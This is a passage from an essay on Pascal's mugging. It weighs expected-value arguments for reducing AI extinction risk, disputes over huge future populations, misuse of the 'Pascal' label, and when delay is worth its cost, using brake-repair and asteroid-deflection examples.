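As a rough estimate, if 10,000 people could together lower the risk by one percentage point over their careers, each would lower it by one in a million on average, which is Lewis's threshold. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 lives saved per career, not counting future people. But nobody knows whether the total effect would be one percentage point or a hundredth of that, and some of the work could increase the risk. The commenter who proposed the reversal test worries about this in a world where advanced AI is still very remote, because early safety research might then speed up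 the development of dangerous systems or lead the field in the wrong direction.

For donors, the case for preventing an AI catastrophe may depend on the distant future. In a passage Thorstad quotes, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that spending $1 billion carefully would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the money saves 80,000 people in expectation, at $12,500 each, which is worse than a charity that saves a life for $5,000. If the donor also counts Balfour's ten quadrillion future people, the cost falls to one cent per life.

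Some critics say that this vast future is the Pascalian part. A commenter under Brennan's essay adds that a high risk of extinction makes such a future less likely. If the risk stayed at 10% a century, people who survived this century could expect about nine more centuries. On Balfour's assumption of roughly a billion lives per century, that is 9 billion future lives, about a millionth of ten quadrillion.

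The larger number requires the risk to fall steeply and then stay low for a very long time. Thorstad finds this implausible and objects when people defend it by giving it a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, without new evidence. He says anyone can name further possibilities, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. Chappell replies that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default either, and that even a 1% chance of an enormous future is enough to make the expected stakes high.

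Thorstad also argues that defenders can't fall back on a 1% chance many times, because each time divides the expected payoff by 100. After a dozen steps, ten quadrillion lives have become a hundred-millionth of a life. But the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog starts from 10^52 future people, and would still have 10^28 left. When the answer depends this much on a starting figure that nobody can check, the agent has good reason to be suspicious. She has much less reason when someone argues that people alive now face a risk of several percent, and describes a plausible way to reduce it. Many appeals combine the two arguments, so she may have to separate them before deciding how suspicious to be.

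### When people misuse the label

Mentioning Pascal can also be a way to avoid an argument. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complains that people do this whenever a payoff is large. His example is cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Someone notices that the payoff could be a thousand years of life, and that the argument would work even if the chance of success were tiny. She concludes that the chance is tiny and stops thinking about it. But the size of a payoff doesn't show that its probability is low. Yudkowsky's estimate of cryonics may be too generous, but showing that would require an argument about freezing and reviving brains.

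*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* (2026), by Bentham's Bulldog, makes a similar complaint. He had argued that because there are about 10^18 insects, even a 10% chance that they feel intense pain means they account for nearly all the intense pain we should expect in the world. Many readers called this a Pascal's mugging. He replies that if people could ignore a 10% risk, they could play Russian roulette with any gun that had more than ten chambers.

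He also suspects that people use the label "Pascal's mugging" mostly when a conclusion would require them to change their lives. He claims that nobody applies it to the fear that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear. This is one blogger's impression, and his point about 10% risks doesn't answer the charge against his arguments about 10^52 future people. But the danger for the heuristic is real, because Rupert wanted suspicion to make an agent think for longer, and a reader can use the label to stop thinking about an argument.

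One remedy is to ask for a numerical probability. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), also by Yudkowsky, retells a conversation from 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions. Fermi called them a remote possibility. Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

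In the same essay, Yudkowsky says that people who plan their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff are almost certain to fail, unless they have underestimated the chance. Bentham's Bulldog tells people not to dismiss risks above 1 in 10,000 as muggings. Both can be right, because someone who stakes a career on one long shot gives up far more than someone who takes a precaution.

### What a delay costs

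Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes need a $300 repair, and she thinks there is a 70% chance he is right. If he is wrong, a second opinion the next day has a 50% chance of showing that, so waiting saves her 0.3 × 0.5 × $300 = $45 on average. But if he is right, driving for another day carries, say, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. At $10 million a life, that risk is equivalent to a $1,000 loss, so her expected loss is 0.7 × $1,000 = $700. She shouldn't wait unless she can leave the car at home until she has the second opinion.

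In general, if s is the chance that the advice is sound, L the loss from delaying sound advice, r the chance that more thought would expose bad advice, and c the cost of following it, waiting is worthwhile when

(1 − s) × r × c > s × L.

The formula is useful only when L comes from evidence. If the mugger can choose L, he can always make waiting look too expensive.

The later a government acts to deflect an asteroid, the harder the push has to be. Ignoring the details of its orbit, an asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to move about 6,400 kilometres off course to miss. A push that changes its speed by one centimetre per second moves it that far in about 20 years. With one year left, the push would have to be 20 times as strong. *Heaven Can't Wait* (Marks, 2015), which criticises planetary defence policy, opens with a NASA administrator telling Congress in 2013 that asteroids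 were not a near-term worry. A government can wait until astronomers find a dangerous asteroid before deciding whether to deflect it, but it can't postpone the search for long without losing the time it would need to act.

Brennan makes a similar case about climate change and acid rain, where waiting for certainty meant waiting until the damage had happened. Brennan wants governments to regulate AI before they are sure that it is dangerous. Under the heuristic, an agent should think longer before she acts, but either regulating AI or releasing a powerful new system could count as the act. Delay is cautious only when the situation stays safe in the meantime, and if she is suspicious of the case for regulation, developers remain free to continue while she thinks. If she treats the release as the risky act instead, she should hold it up under the same rule.

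When time is short, the agent can consider how her estimate has been changing. A commenter under Lewis's post describes a debate in which one speaker says that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. Her opponent spends a minute on an objection that lowers the estimate to 0.1%, and another minute on one that lowers it to 0.01%. He has five more objections that are just as good but no time to give them. A listener who has to decide now shouldn't settle on 0.01%, because she can expect the remaining objections to lower it further. If each of them also cut the estimate tenfold, it would end up at one in a billion. That is probably too low, since people tend to start with their best objections and the later ones may overlap with them.

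She should also check where the deadline comes from. Any astronomer can calculate when an asteroid will arrive, but a stranger who says there is no time to explain may have invented the urgency to stop her from thinking.
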